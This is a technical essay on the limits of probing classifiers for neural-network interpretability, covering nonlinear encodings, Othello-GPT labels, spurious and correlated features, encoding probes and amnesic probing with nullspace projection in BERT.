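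Probing each token of a layer separately is also weaker than probing them all together. Suppose the property is whether two nouns in a sentence have the same grammatical number, and each noun is independently singular or plural with equal probability. At layer 0, each noun's vector identifies only that noun's number, so the chance of a match given either vector alone is still 50%. The two vectors together determine whether the nouns match. A researcher who probes each token separately could therefore find zero bits about the property at every token, even though the layer contains the full bit.

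A joint probe avoids this problem but needs far more training examples than a probe on one token, because it has more inputs. For a ten-word sentence, BERT's 768-number vectors give it 7,680 inputs.

### Reliance that leaves no trace in the output

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Let $Z$ be the property and $W$ some other feature of the input, both fair coin flips and independent of each other. Suppose the representation is $R = Z \oplus W$, where $\oplus$ stands for XOR, and the model simply outputs it:

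| $Z$ | $W$ | Representation and output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Flipping $Z$ while keeping $W$ the same always flips the output, so the output depends on the property for every input. But half the inputs with $R = 1$ have $Z = 0$ and half have $Z = 1$, and the same is true of the inputs with $R = 0$. So $I(Z;R) = 0$, and even a probe with unlimited computing power could only guess. The inequality still holds, with zero on both sides. The argument fails because it assumes that reliance on a property must leave information about it in the output.

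At this site, the model arguably encodes only whether $Z$ and $W$ differ, so there is no encoding of $Z$ here for it to rely on. But a network cannot compute the XOR without first having access to both bits, so the model must have relied on $Z$ somewhere earlier, and the null result at this later site is not evidence against that.

$R$ carries no information about $Z$ only if $W$ is equally often 0 and 1. If $W$ is 1 for just 10% of inputs, $R$ equals $Z$ the other 90% of the time and carries 0.531 bits about it. Exact cancellation is probably rare in practice, but partial cancellation could easily make a probe's score look unimpressive.

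The premise holds again if the correct answer to the task reveals the property. Lasri and colleagues set a weaker condition, that a model can solve the task only with information about the property. Deciding whether two nouns have the same number meets their condition, since it requires knowing the number of the first noun, but the answer "same" doesn't reveal whether that noun is singular or plural. In agreement, the correct verb form does reveal the subject's number. If a model does well on agreement, its output must therefore carry information about number, and a researcher can calculate how much from the model's accuracy.

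If no such task is available, it may help to hold the other variable fixed. Among inputs with $W = 0$, the representation equals $Z$, so a probe can extract the full bit. The conditional mutual information $I(Z;R \mid W)$ is 1 bit, even though $I(Z;R) = 0$. Conditional probing with $W$ as the baseline is meant to measure this quantity, but a linear probe that receives both $R$ and $W$ would still fail, because recovering $Z$ from them is another XOR. Training a separate probe for each value of $W$ works, as long as the researcher has thought of $W$.

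### Information that the probe cannot reach

The data processing inequality applies to mutual information, but Lasri and colleagues measure V-information with a linear probe. Since V-information never exceeds mutual information, their positive results still show that the representation contains information about the property, but a linear score of zero puts no upper limit on how much it contains.

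V-information doesn't obey the inequality because computation can increase it, as in Xu and colleagues' example of decryption. An output can therefore contain more linearly extractable information about a property than the representation the network computed it from.

XOR gives the simplest example. Suppose layer 6 stores two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, as two separate numbers, and the property is $Z = a \oplus b$. The four possible representations are the corners of a square, and $Z$ is 1 at two opposite corners and 0 at the other two. No straight line separates the two pairs. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives both labels a probability of 50% at every corner, so the V-information is exactly zero. (A line can still put three of the four corners on the correct side. This is one of the cases in which accuracy and bits come apart.)

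The feed-forward block of layer 7 needs just two neurons to change this:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sum is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 if they don't, so a linear probe can now read $Z$ perfectly. The V-information for linear probes has gone from 0 to 1 bit in a single layer, while the mutual information was 1 bit all along. If the model then outputs this sum, its answer depends entirely on a property that a linear probe could not detect at layer 6.

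Even at the last layer, where the model's own output layer is linear, a linear probe can miss a property that the model's output reveals. This cannot happen when the output is a choice between two options, but a language model chooses among thousands of words. In the example above, a linear output layer could assign a different word to each corner of the square, since a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three. If the words at two opposite corners are nouns and the other two are verbs, the chosen word reveals its part of speech, even though no linear probe could extract it from the last layer.

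### A nonlinear encoding in a trained network

Trained networks sometimes use encodings that linear probes miss. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one item at a time and store all the information they retain in a single vector. The GRUs were trained to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. At each step of the repetition, the GRU received its own previous output as input.

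The set-up removes most doubts about a null result. Everything the GRU retains from the sequence has to pass through its state at the end of the reading phase, so only that vector matters. The correct output is the sequence itself, so the output reveals the property. GRUs with a state of 64 numbers repeated 97% of the sequences perfectly, so their states must contain those sequences.

A linear probe on this state had an accuracy of 1%. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that many researchers would try next, managed 4%. The researchers also trained probes with the same architecture as the GRU's own decoder, and ran everything again on GRUs that had learned the task without feedback from their previous answers:

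| Probe on the 64-number state | GRU trained with feedback (%) | GRU trained without feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 89 |
| MLP | 4 | 95 |
| Copy of the decoder, without feedback | 25 | 98 |
| Copy of the decoder, with feedback | 98 | 100 |
| Probe designed for this encoding | 97 | 96 |

The GRUs trained with feedback had learned to store the position of a symbol as a magnitude. Each symbol has its own direction, and the network adds these directions together on a scale that shrinks with each position. In a toy version that the researchers built to illustrate the idea, the state is

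$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3 + 0.064\,x_4 + \dots$$

where $x_1$ is the vector for the first symbol. The scales after the first add up to less than 0.67, so the first symbol dominates and the network can identify it. It outputs this symbol, receives it back as input and subtracts it, which leaves the second symbol dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. The linear probe and the MLP had to name all the symbols at once, and they never learned to do the peeling.

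The network uses this encoding. When the researchers replaced one symbol in the state with another by adding the correctly scaled difference between the two symbols' vectors, the GRU produced the altered sequence 87% of the time. Interventions that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, worked 1% of the time or less.

The linear probe reached at least 97% in GRUs with 512 or more numbers in their state, so this result does not show that linear probes usually fail. The researchers did not test transformers, and they concede that an onion representation only suits data that a network reads back in a fixed order. They suspect that large language models are under similar pressure to compress, because they have to fit many features into a comparatively small residual stream. The experiment does show that two standard probe families can both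 give a null result when the information is present. The probe that succeeded had the same architecture as the component that reads the state, as the architectural bottleneck principle recommends.

### How powerful should the probe be?

These cases are a reason to try more powerful probes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a nonlinear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats the case for nonlinear probes as settled and asks which nonlinear families are principled.

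*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much results can differ between two probe families. The researchers took representations from models that predict the properties of molecules and materials, and removed whatever a linear regression could predict from chemical composition. They then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone, from what remained. A linear probe explained none of the variation, but gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, explained between 68% and 95% of it.

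The study treats the trees' success as a misleading inflation of the score and recommends linear probes for representations processed in this way. Linear probes are reasonable for measuring what remains linearly accessible, but their score is misleading about reliance because information about composition was still present in nonlinear form. A network with nonlinear layers might be able to use that information, although its presence doesn't show that the network does.

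A sanity check should use a more powerful probe than one would choose for locating an encoding. If a weak probe misses a property that the model uses, the investigation stops, whereas a powerful probe that finds a property the model does not use leads only to an unnecessary causal test. The probe still needs some restrictions, because almost every property would pass a check with an unrestricted probe.

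### A label that the model does not use

The best-known false lead in this area involved both the probe and the label. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random Othello games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation couldn't explain this, since a model trained on games using only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, so it was reasonable to expect the model to track those colours.

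Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20.4%, only slightly better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. With one hidden layer added to the probes, the error fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

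The best linear probe found almost nothing about disc colour, even though it was right 79.6% of the time. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right 53% + 23.5% = 76.5% of the time.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Instead of black and white, they used "mine" and "yours". Their results at the best layer were:

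| Labels | Probe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0 |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 98.7 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6 |

A disc's colour is the XOR of its owner ("mine" or "yours") and whose turn it is. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. A linear probe cannot compute this XOR, but a probe with a hidden layer can, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded. A linear probe for black and white trained only on odd-numbered moves should have worked, because it would in effect have been a probe for "mine" and "yours".

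Nanda and colleagues then checked that the model uses this encoding. They added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream to flip a disc, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. Li and colleagues had got a similar result (0.12) with a more complicated method based on their nonlinear probe. So the model was using information about the discs that a linear probe with colour labels had almost completely missed.

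A more powerful probe and a better label both overturn the null result, but the better label is more informative. It showed what the model represents and gave a simple direction for the intervention. It also explained other parts of the network, such as attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

There is no general procedure for finding the right label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the failure of every probe a researcher tries is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that a representation contains neither the property nor a correlated feature that a probe could detect instead. But the variable a model tracks need not correlate with the researcher's label at all. Someone who doesn't know whose turn it is can infer almost nothing about a disc's colour from the fact that it is "mine".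 Failing to find colour is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't track ownership.

### What a credible null result contains

Even with the right sites, label and probe family, a probe can fail for lack of data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out when this happens for probes for social bias in language models. These probes use a model's hidden states to predict which demographic group a text is about. Hai and Li score them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

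They tested six models on gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained an explicit marker such as *man* or *woman*, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases. When only 30% of the sentences had a marker and the rest had random labels, the AUC for the same models dropped to between 0.67 and 0.73. Most of this drop follows from simple arithmetic. In 49% of pairs neither sentence has a marker, and the probe can only guess. Even if it ranks all the other pairs correctly, its AUC is

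$$0.51 + \frac{0.49}{2} = 0.755$$

Under their assumptions, no probe can do better than this, however complex, because the unmarked sentences contain no information about the property.

Chance variation makes low scores harder still to interpret. If a probe has learned nothing, its AUC on a test set with $n_+$ examples of one class and $n_-$ of the other varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

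$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

With 300 test examples, half from each class, the standard error of the AUC at chance is 0.033. For an 80% chance of detecting a real signal with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the true AUC would have to be at least 0.58, or 0.53 with 3,000 examples. These figures are slightly optimistic for cross-validation scores, which Hai and Li found to vary about 20 to 30% more than the formula predicts.

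The formula also leaves out the data needed to train the probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, probes that had to learn the right direction from data needed 2 to 2.5 times as many marked sentences as an ideal probe would. When a signal is too weak for the sample, they recommend calling the audit "underpowered" rather than calling the model "unbiased". A report of a null result should therefore give the smallest effect the experiment could have detected and the sizes of the training and test sets.

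It should also give results for several probe families. A linear probe and a small MLP are the obvious starting points, but the GRU experiment shows why at least one probe should resemble the part of the network that would have to read the representation. Larger families need more data, so a large probe's failure on a small dataset is only weak evidence that the property can't be extracted. If the label might combine two variables, as colour combines ownership and turn, the researcher can try other labels or train separate probes for different values of the second variable.

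A null result is strongest when the probe reads all of a layer's token vectors together, after the layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the researcher probed only some of these vectors, the report should describe the other paths by which the model could still use the property. For example, a null result at the masked position doesn't rule out that the model gets the property from the vector of any other word.

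Finally, a null result needs a positive control, a case where the researcher knows the information is present and can check that the probe finds it. Csordás and colleagues had two. In the GRUs trained without feedback, the linear probe and the MLP recovered sequences from a 64-number state, so their failure on the other GRUs was not due to a fault in how the probes were trained. But this control only showed that the probes work on the kind of encoding those GRUs use, and the same probes missed the onion representation. The copy of the decoder was the more informative control because it recovered the sequences from the same vectors on which the other probes had failed.

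For a language model, agreement can supply a control of the same kind. Suppose a researcher looks for some other property in BERT's layer 6, and a linear probe, an MLP and a copy of the later layers each extract less than 0.02 bits about it from all the token vectors together. With the same number of examples, the same probes extract 0.9 bits about the subject's number from the same vectors, and the experiment would have detected anything above 0.05 bits. These results would be good evidence that layer 6 contains no usable encoding of the property under that label. A single linear probe performing at chance on a single token would leave almost every explanation open, including that the model relies on the property.

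## How a model comes to encode what it does not need

A probe can also succeed when the model does not need the property. The property may have come from the input or from pretrained word vectors, and may remain in the representation because nothing in training removes it. The probe may instead be detecting another property that usually occurs with the labelled one. Or it may have learned the task from its own training examples, a possibility that control tasks test for.

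The best-known experiments on this question are old and used small networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, made a property useless for a network's training task and then checked whether a probe could still find it.

### Training on a single tense

The task was natural language inference, in which a network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The examples came from MultiNLI, a dataset with 392,702 training pairs. Tense could plausibly help with this task, since *Anna lived in Rome* does not imply *Anna lives in Rome*.

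The researchers kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell one answer from another. They did the same for the grammatical number of the subject (102,452 pairs, all singular) and of the object (43,178 pairs, all singular). For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of MultiNLI in which the property varied. Their sorting rules agreed with an existing set of labels only 88 to 89% of the time, so the "constant" datasets probably contained some exceptions.

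Each network turned a sentence into a single vector. One added up the sentence's word vectors. The other three ran an LSTM over the sentence in both directions (a BiLSTM) and kept either its last state, the average of its states, or the maximum of each entry across its states. The researchers then froze the network and trained a probe with 200 hidden units on the sentence vectors. The words most closely tied to the property never appeared in both the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising words could not explain a good score.

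These are the probe's accuracies for the BiLSTM that averages its states, where guessing would score 50%:

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varies (%) | Pretrained word vectors, property constant (%) | Random word vectors, property varies (%) | Random word vectors, property constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 | 68.50 | 69.12 |
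| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 | 63.89 | 63.77 |

Making the property useless had almost no effect on accuracy. In twelve comparisons using pretrained word vectors, covering four networks and three properties, accuracy dropped by at most 2.6 points and rose slightly in two cases.

### What the word vectors already contain

Much of this information came from the word vectors. The networks started with GloVe vectors, which had already been trained on word co-occurrence, and adjusted them while learning the task. When Ravichander and colleagues instead started with random vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy on the averaging BiLSTM fell from 82.48% to 61.40% for tense and from 76.53% to 67.68% for subject number. The network's accuracy on inference itself also fell, from 70.05% to 63.33%, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the vectors, but the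 drop for tense was much larger. It would therefore be mostly wrong to credit inference training with teaching the original network about tense.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, raises the same suspicion about large language models. From names alone, linear probes on Llama-2-7B explain 87% of the variation in places' coordinates and 78% of the variation in historical figures' years of death. Averages of static word vectors, which involve no language model, explain 50 to 59% for coordinates and 42 to 57% for years. Static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which don't confuse people or places that share a name, reach 79% and 80% on the items they cover. Llama's advantage over the word vectors comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations might also achieve.

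Barenholtz found a similar pattern for sentences that describe pain. Static vectors separated them from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. Barenholtz concludes that decoding alone cannot distinguish a represented property from fixed word associations, but does not claim that language models lack such representations and does not address causal evidence.

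A model may use a property it inherits from its word vectors. BERT's word vector for *boys* may well encode that the word is plural before the first layer, and BERT could rely on that information when it chooses a verb. Comparisons with word vectors show where information came from, but not whether the model uses it.

### A letter inserted at random

It is hard to be certain that a property of natural sentences is useless, so Ravichander and colleagues also invented a task. The premise and hypothesis were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the hypothesis followed from the premise if both began with the same letter, so *ab* followed from *a* but *ba* did not. They then inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter of some strings, and the probe had to detect whether a string contained one.

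They created four versions of the data. The accuracies below are for a BiLSTM with 200 units, which solved the task perfectly in every version. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Condition | Strings that contain *c* | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with *a* | 93.6 |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that begin with *a* | 91.1 |
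| Full | Both strings, whenever the hypothesis follows | 100.0 |

The name "uncorrelated" is slightly misleading. The *c* alone doesn't predict the answer, but a premise contains *c* exactly when it begins with *a*, so a network could look for *c* instead of checking the first letter. The *c* is useless only in the noise condition, where the probe still found it 90.3% of the time.

Smaller networks kept less of this information. As the BiLSTM's size was reduced from 600 units to 10, task accuracy held steady while the probe's accuracy fell. A smaller network may have to discard information the task doesn't require. The size of the probe mattered less. Larger probes were not reliably better, and even a probe with 10 hidden units scored well above chance. This counts against the idea that the probe learned the property itself rather than extracting it from the network, because a larger probe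 should then have had a clear advantage.

They also tried to remove information about *c* from the sentence vectors. During training, a second classifier tried to detect *c*, and the network learned to make it fail. In the noise condition, this classifier did no better than chance, yet a new probe trained afterwards detected *c* with 94.5 to 100% accuracy, which was higher than without suppression. The network had learned to prevent that classifier from detecting *c* without removing the information from the vectors.

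### Need and use

These experiments show that a network can encode a property that its task does not require. It is harder to tell whether the network uses the property. For the past-tense data, Ravichander and colleagues inferred from the task's design that the network did not use tense. But training on a single tense gives a network no reason to learn to ignore tense. If it then received a pair in the present tense, its answer might change because of the tense, which would mean that it relies on tense.

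Another weakness of the comparison is that nobody checked whether the networks used tense when it did vary. If they ignored it then too, we would expect similar probe scores.

The noise condition comes much closer to showing that the network did not use the property. The *c* appeared at random, and the network answered every string pair in the development set correctly, so its answers on those pairs cannot have depended on *c*. This evidence is behavioural, though. Unlike later studies, these experiments did not change an encoding inside a network to see whether the output also changed.

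Ravichander and colleagues concluded that probes should not be used to identify what a model relies on, and wrote that "a negative result here can be more meaningful than a positive one". This fits the argument that a model can rely on a property only if the property is extractable, so a thorough enough null result can rule out reliance. They made a similar point about training a network to suppress a property. If the network keeps its accuracy after training has really removed the property, it doesn't need that property, but a failed attempt at removal doesn't show whether the network needs it.

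### What training removes and what it leaves

A network with random weights preserves much of the information in its input, so some unneeded information may be left over from before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with pictures of shapes in various colours and textures. A linear probe could identify the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image classifier. In another dataset, each picture showed a large letter built from small copies of a different letter. The probe identified each of the two letters over 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance.

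They then trained networks to classify one feature, such as shape. That feature generally became easier to extract than before training, and the others became harder, although they could still be extracted above chance. Training therefore removed some of the unneeded information, but far from all of it.

Whether a probe can decode a feature the model does not need may depend on how simple the feature is. Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on 32-bit strings that contained an easy feature, which a linear classifier can extract, and a hard one, which requires an XOR. A probe could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it had no connection to the label. It could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. If this holds more widely, decoding a property that is hard to compute from the input is better evidence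 that the model uses it than decoding a simple one. However, these networks were very small, and a language model has many more possible uses for a feature.

In a language model, even the idea of an unneeded property is slippery, because the model predicts a token at every position. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given position:

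- In direct learning, the feature helps to predict the very next token.
- In pre-caching, it helps with a later token, whose position can retrieve it through attention.
- In circuit sharing, it is useful at some other position, and because the same weights process every position, it appears here as well.

Researchers retrained Othello-GPT and measured how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing each contributed to its encoding of the board. For squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, the contribution of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed positively. Probes could still recover the state of these squares better than chance, but less accurately than for squares that do affect the next legal moves, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

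Pre-caching makes it harder to show that an encoding is spurious, because an encoding that does nothing for the next token may be essential five tokens later. A researcher therefore has to check later predictions too. Circuit sharing can produce an encoding that nothing uses at that position. Neither mechanism seems to explain much of the syntactic information that probes find, at least in small models. When Rofin and colleagues trained tiny language models on children's stories with pre-caching blocked, the models predicted much worse, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations scored about the same. Direct learning contributed far more to those features than pre-caching did.

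A model may also keep encoding a property after that property's influence on its output has peaked. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed a 410-million-parameter and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model through training. The models' predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at steps 256 and 128 respectively and then moved away, but probes could still extract word frequency for the rest of the 143,000 steps. The models may still have been using it, since frequency could contribute to a better prediction. Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training loss responds to changes along a probe's directions, but they warn that even this is not evidence of use.

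### Properties that occur together

A probe can also score well when the property itself isn't in the representation, by detecting something else that predicts the label. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, using sentences with attractors between subject and verb. The probe scored 93%, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common answer and 84.7% for a classifier that received only the last word before the verb. That word is probably often an attractor, so a classifier can do well by answering "singular" after a plural noun. Much of the probe's score could come from this shortcut.

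One might expect a probe to ignore such shortcuts when the property itself is perfectly readable. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it may not. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the representation has two entries, $z_1$ for the property and $z_2$ for something that usually accompanies it. Most examples are at $(y, y)$ and a few exceptions are at $(3y, -y)$. The sign of $z_1$ always gives the right label. A probe that uses only $z_1$ therefore makes no mistakes, and the closest examples lie at a distance of 1 from its boundary. If the probe weights both entries equally, the distances for the usual examples and the exceptions are

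$$\frac{y(y + y)}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}, \qquad \frac{y(3y - y)}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}$$

This probe also makes no mistakes, and its margin is 1.41 instead of 1. Maximum-margin training will therefore produce it, and ordinary logistic regression on separable data approaches the same solution given enough training. The resulting direction mixes the property and its companion equally, which is a problem for anyone using the probe's weights to locate the property.

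In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One set of probes predicted whether a restaurant review praised the service. In their training data, the opinion of the food matched the opinion of the service 90% of the time. Klein then used pairs of reviews that differed in their opinion of the food but not of the service. In Qwen, changing the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54 to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, even though all the probes in this comparison were statistically tied for accuracy. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing the gender moved the score by 9 to 42% of the corresponding gap.

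The main cause was the probes' training data. Whether a reviewer writes in the first person has nothing to do with sentiment in ordinary reviews, but when Klein selected training reviews so that the two went together, the probes' sentiment scores came to depend on the use of first person. With balanced training data, the effect mostly disappeared, except in the restaurant reviews, where it shrank to between 2 and 28% for Qwen's most accurate probes. The model's directions for food and service were closely aligned in those reviews, so balancing the labels could not fully separate them. These experiments measured only how the probe's score changed when the text changed, so they don't establish what the model does with the information.

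### Predicting representations from properties

Another way to separate correlated properties is to run the probe backwards. In the encoding probe of Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, a linear regression receives a list of properties and predicts the representation. Its error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the representation that the properties fail to predict:

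$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

$SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total squared variation in the representation and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is what remains after the prediction. The researchers fit the regression with all the properties, remove one group, fit it again and record how much the unexplained variance rises. The increase is that group's contribution beyond all the others. This measure also puts different properties on one scale, which ordinary probes cannot do. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the two tasks differ too much in difficulty to tell from these scores which property shapes the representation more.

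The encoding probe reversed the order. In the basic version of wav2vec2, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity. After the researchers trained the model further to recognise speakers, its top layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker's identity. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds in those layers with above-baseline accuracy, but removing speech sounds from the regression barely raised the unexplained variance.

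Shen and colleagues also asked whether probes for syntax only detect which words are present. They described each word by a static vector and by syntactic features such as its part of speech and its depth in the syntax tree. In both BERT and wav2vec2, removing only the syntactic features raised the unexplained variance, though less than removing the word vectors did. Word identity as captured by those vectors therefore cannot account for all of the syntactic information.

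The answer depends on which predictors the researcher includes in the regression. A static vector is the same for *saw* the tool and *saw* the verb, but a part-of-speech label tells them apart. Syntax would therefore appear to contribute even if BERT encoded only the difference in meaning. Overlap can also hide a contribution. If two properties always occur together, removing either one changes nothing because the other predicts the same part of the representation, so the researcher cannot tell from the regression which of them the model encodes.

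Comparisons between groups of properties also depend on how many numbers describe each group. When the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the same number they used for acoustic features, the words' contribution to wav2vec2's representations fell to about 57% of its original size. They therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same property across models. The regression is also linear, so it can miss properties that the model encodes nonlinearly.

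Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational and cannot establish what role a property plays in the model's computation. The share of the variance a property explains, whether large or small, does not show whether the model uses it. Later layers can amplify a direction along which representations hardly vary, so a property that contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction could still decide the output.

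## From finding an encoding to testing it: amnesic probing

A probe can also locate what a causal test should change. A linear probe reads a property along a single direction, so removing that direction removes everything the probe was using. Elazar and colleagues built a test on this idea and called it amnesic probing because it is meant to make a model forget one property while keeping everything else.

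### Iterative nullspace projection

For the erasure they used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had introduced in *Null It Out* (2020) as a way to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors. It uses the weights $\theta$ of a trained linear probe to build a projection matrix:

$$P = I - \frac{\theta\theta^\top}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}, \qquad r' = Pr = r - \frac{\theta^\top r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

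$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The projection subtracts the part of $r$ that lies along $\theta$ and keeps everything at right angles to it. Every altered vector $r'$ satisfies $\theta^\top r' = 0$, so the probe's output depends only on its constant $b$ and is the same for every noun. The vectors with $\theta^\top r = 0$ form the nullspace of $\theta$, which gives the method its name.

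A single projection is rarely enough. Suppose that representations have only two entries and that the data consist of four nouns:

| Noun | Number | Original vector | After one projection | After two projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singular | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| B | Singular | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| C | Plural | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| D | Plural | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |

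A maximum-margin probe, the kind Elazar and colleagues used, learns the direction $\theta = (1, 0)$ and classifies all four nouns correctly. Projecting this direction out sets the first entry of each vector to zero. A new probe can still get three of the four right from the second entry, for example by predicting "singular" only when it is above 2, whereas guessing would get two right. The new probe's direction is $(0, 1)$, and projecting that out too gives all four nouns the same vector.

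The full procedure is therefore a loop:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project its direction out of every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar and colleagues stopped when the probe came within one percentage point of that majority rate. If the projections from $K$ rounds are $P^{(1)}$ to $P^{(K)}$, the erased vector is

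$$r' = P^{(K)} \cdots P^{(2)} P^{(1)} r$$

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the whole sequence is equivalent to one projection. Each round removes one direction for a property with two labels and up to 45 for a property with 45 labels, because the probe then has a separate set of weights for each label.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows why the loop matters in trained networks. In a small transformer, a probe had an accuracy of 1.000, and so did a new probe trained after a single direction was removed. However, the loop removes only what linear probes can find, and it may damage other information. In the toy example, it erased everything the vectors contained.

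### The test and its controls

After the erasure, the researcher feeds the altered vectors to the rest of the model and compares its predictions with the original ones. Almost any large change to a network's activations makes its predictions worse, so a drop in accuracy alone is not evidence that the model relies on the erased property. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls.

One control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much damage as the erasure, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

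The other control restores the true label by appending a 32-number vector, different for each label, to each erased representation. The researchers trained these vectors together with an enlarged output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the erasure must have removed something else as well. This control is somewhat lenient because the extra training also helps the model. With the labels added and nothing erased, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original, so a full recovery should reach that higher level.

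### What BERT uses to predict words

Elazar and colleagues first applied the test to BERT's last layer, just before the output layer turns each vector into word probabilities. They did not mask any words, so BERT only had to reproduce the words it had received, and it got about 94% of them right. They tested six properties:

| Property | Majority rate (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction, random directions removed (%) | Word prediction, property erased (%) | Word prediction, true label returned (%) |
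|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

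The probe correctly predicted whether a word starts a phrase 85.1% of the time, well above the majority rate. Erasing this information did not hurt word prediction, where accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The result was the same for phrase ends. The probe found an encoding that the model did not need at this site for this task.

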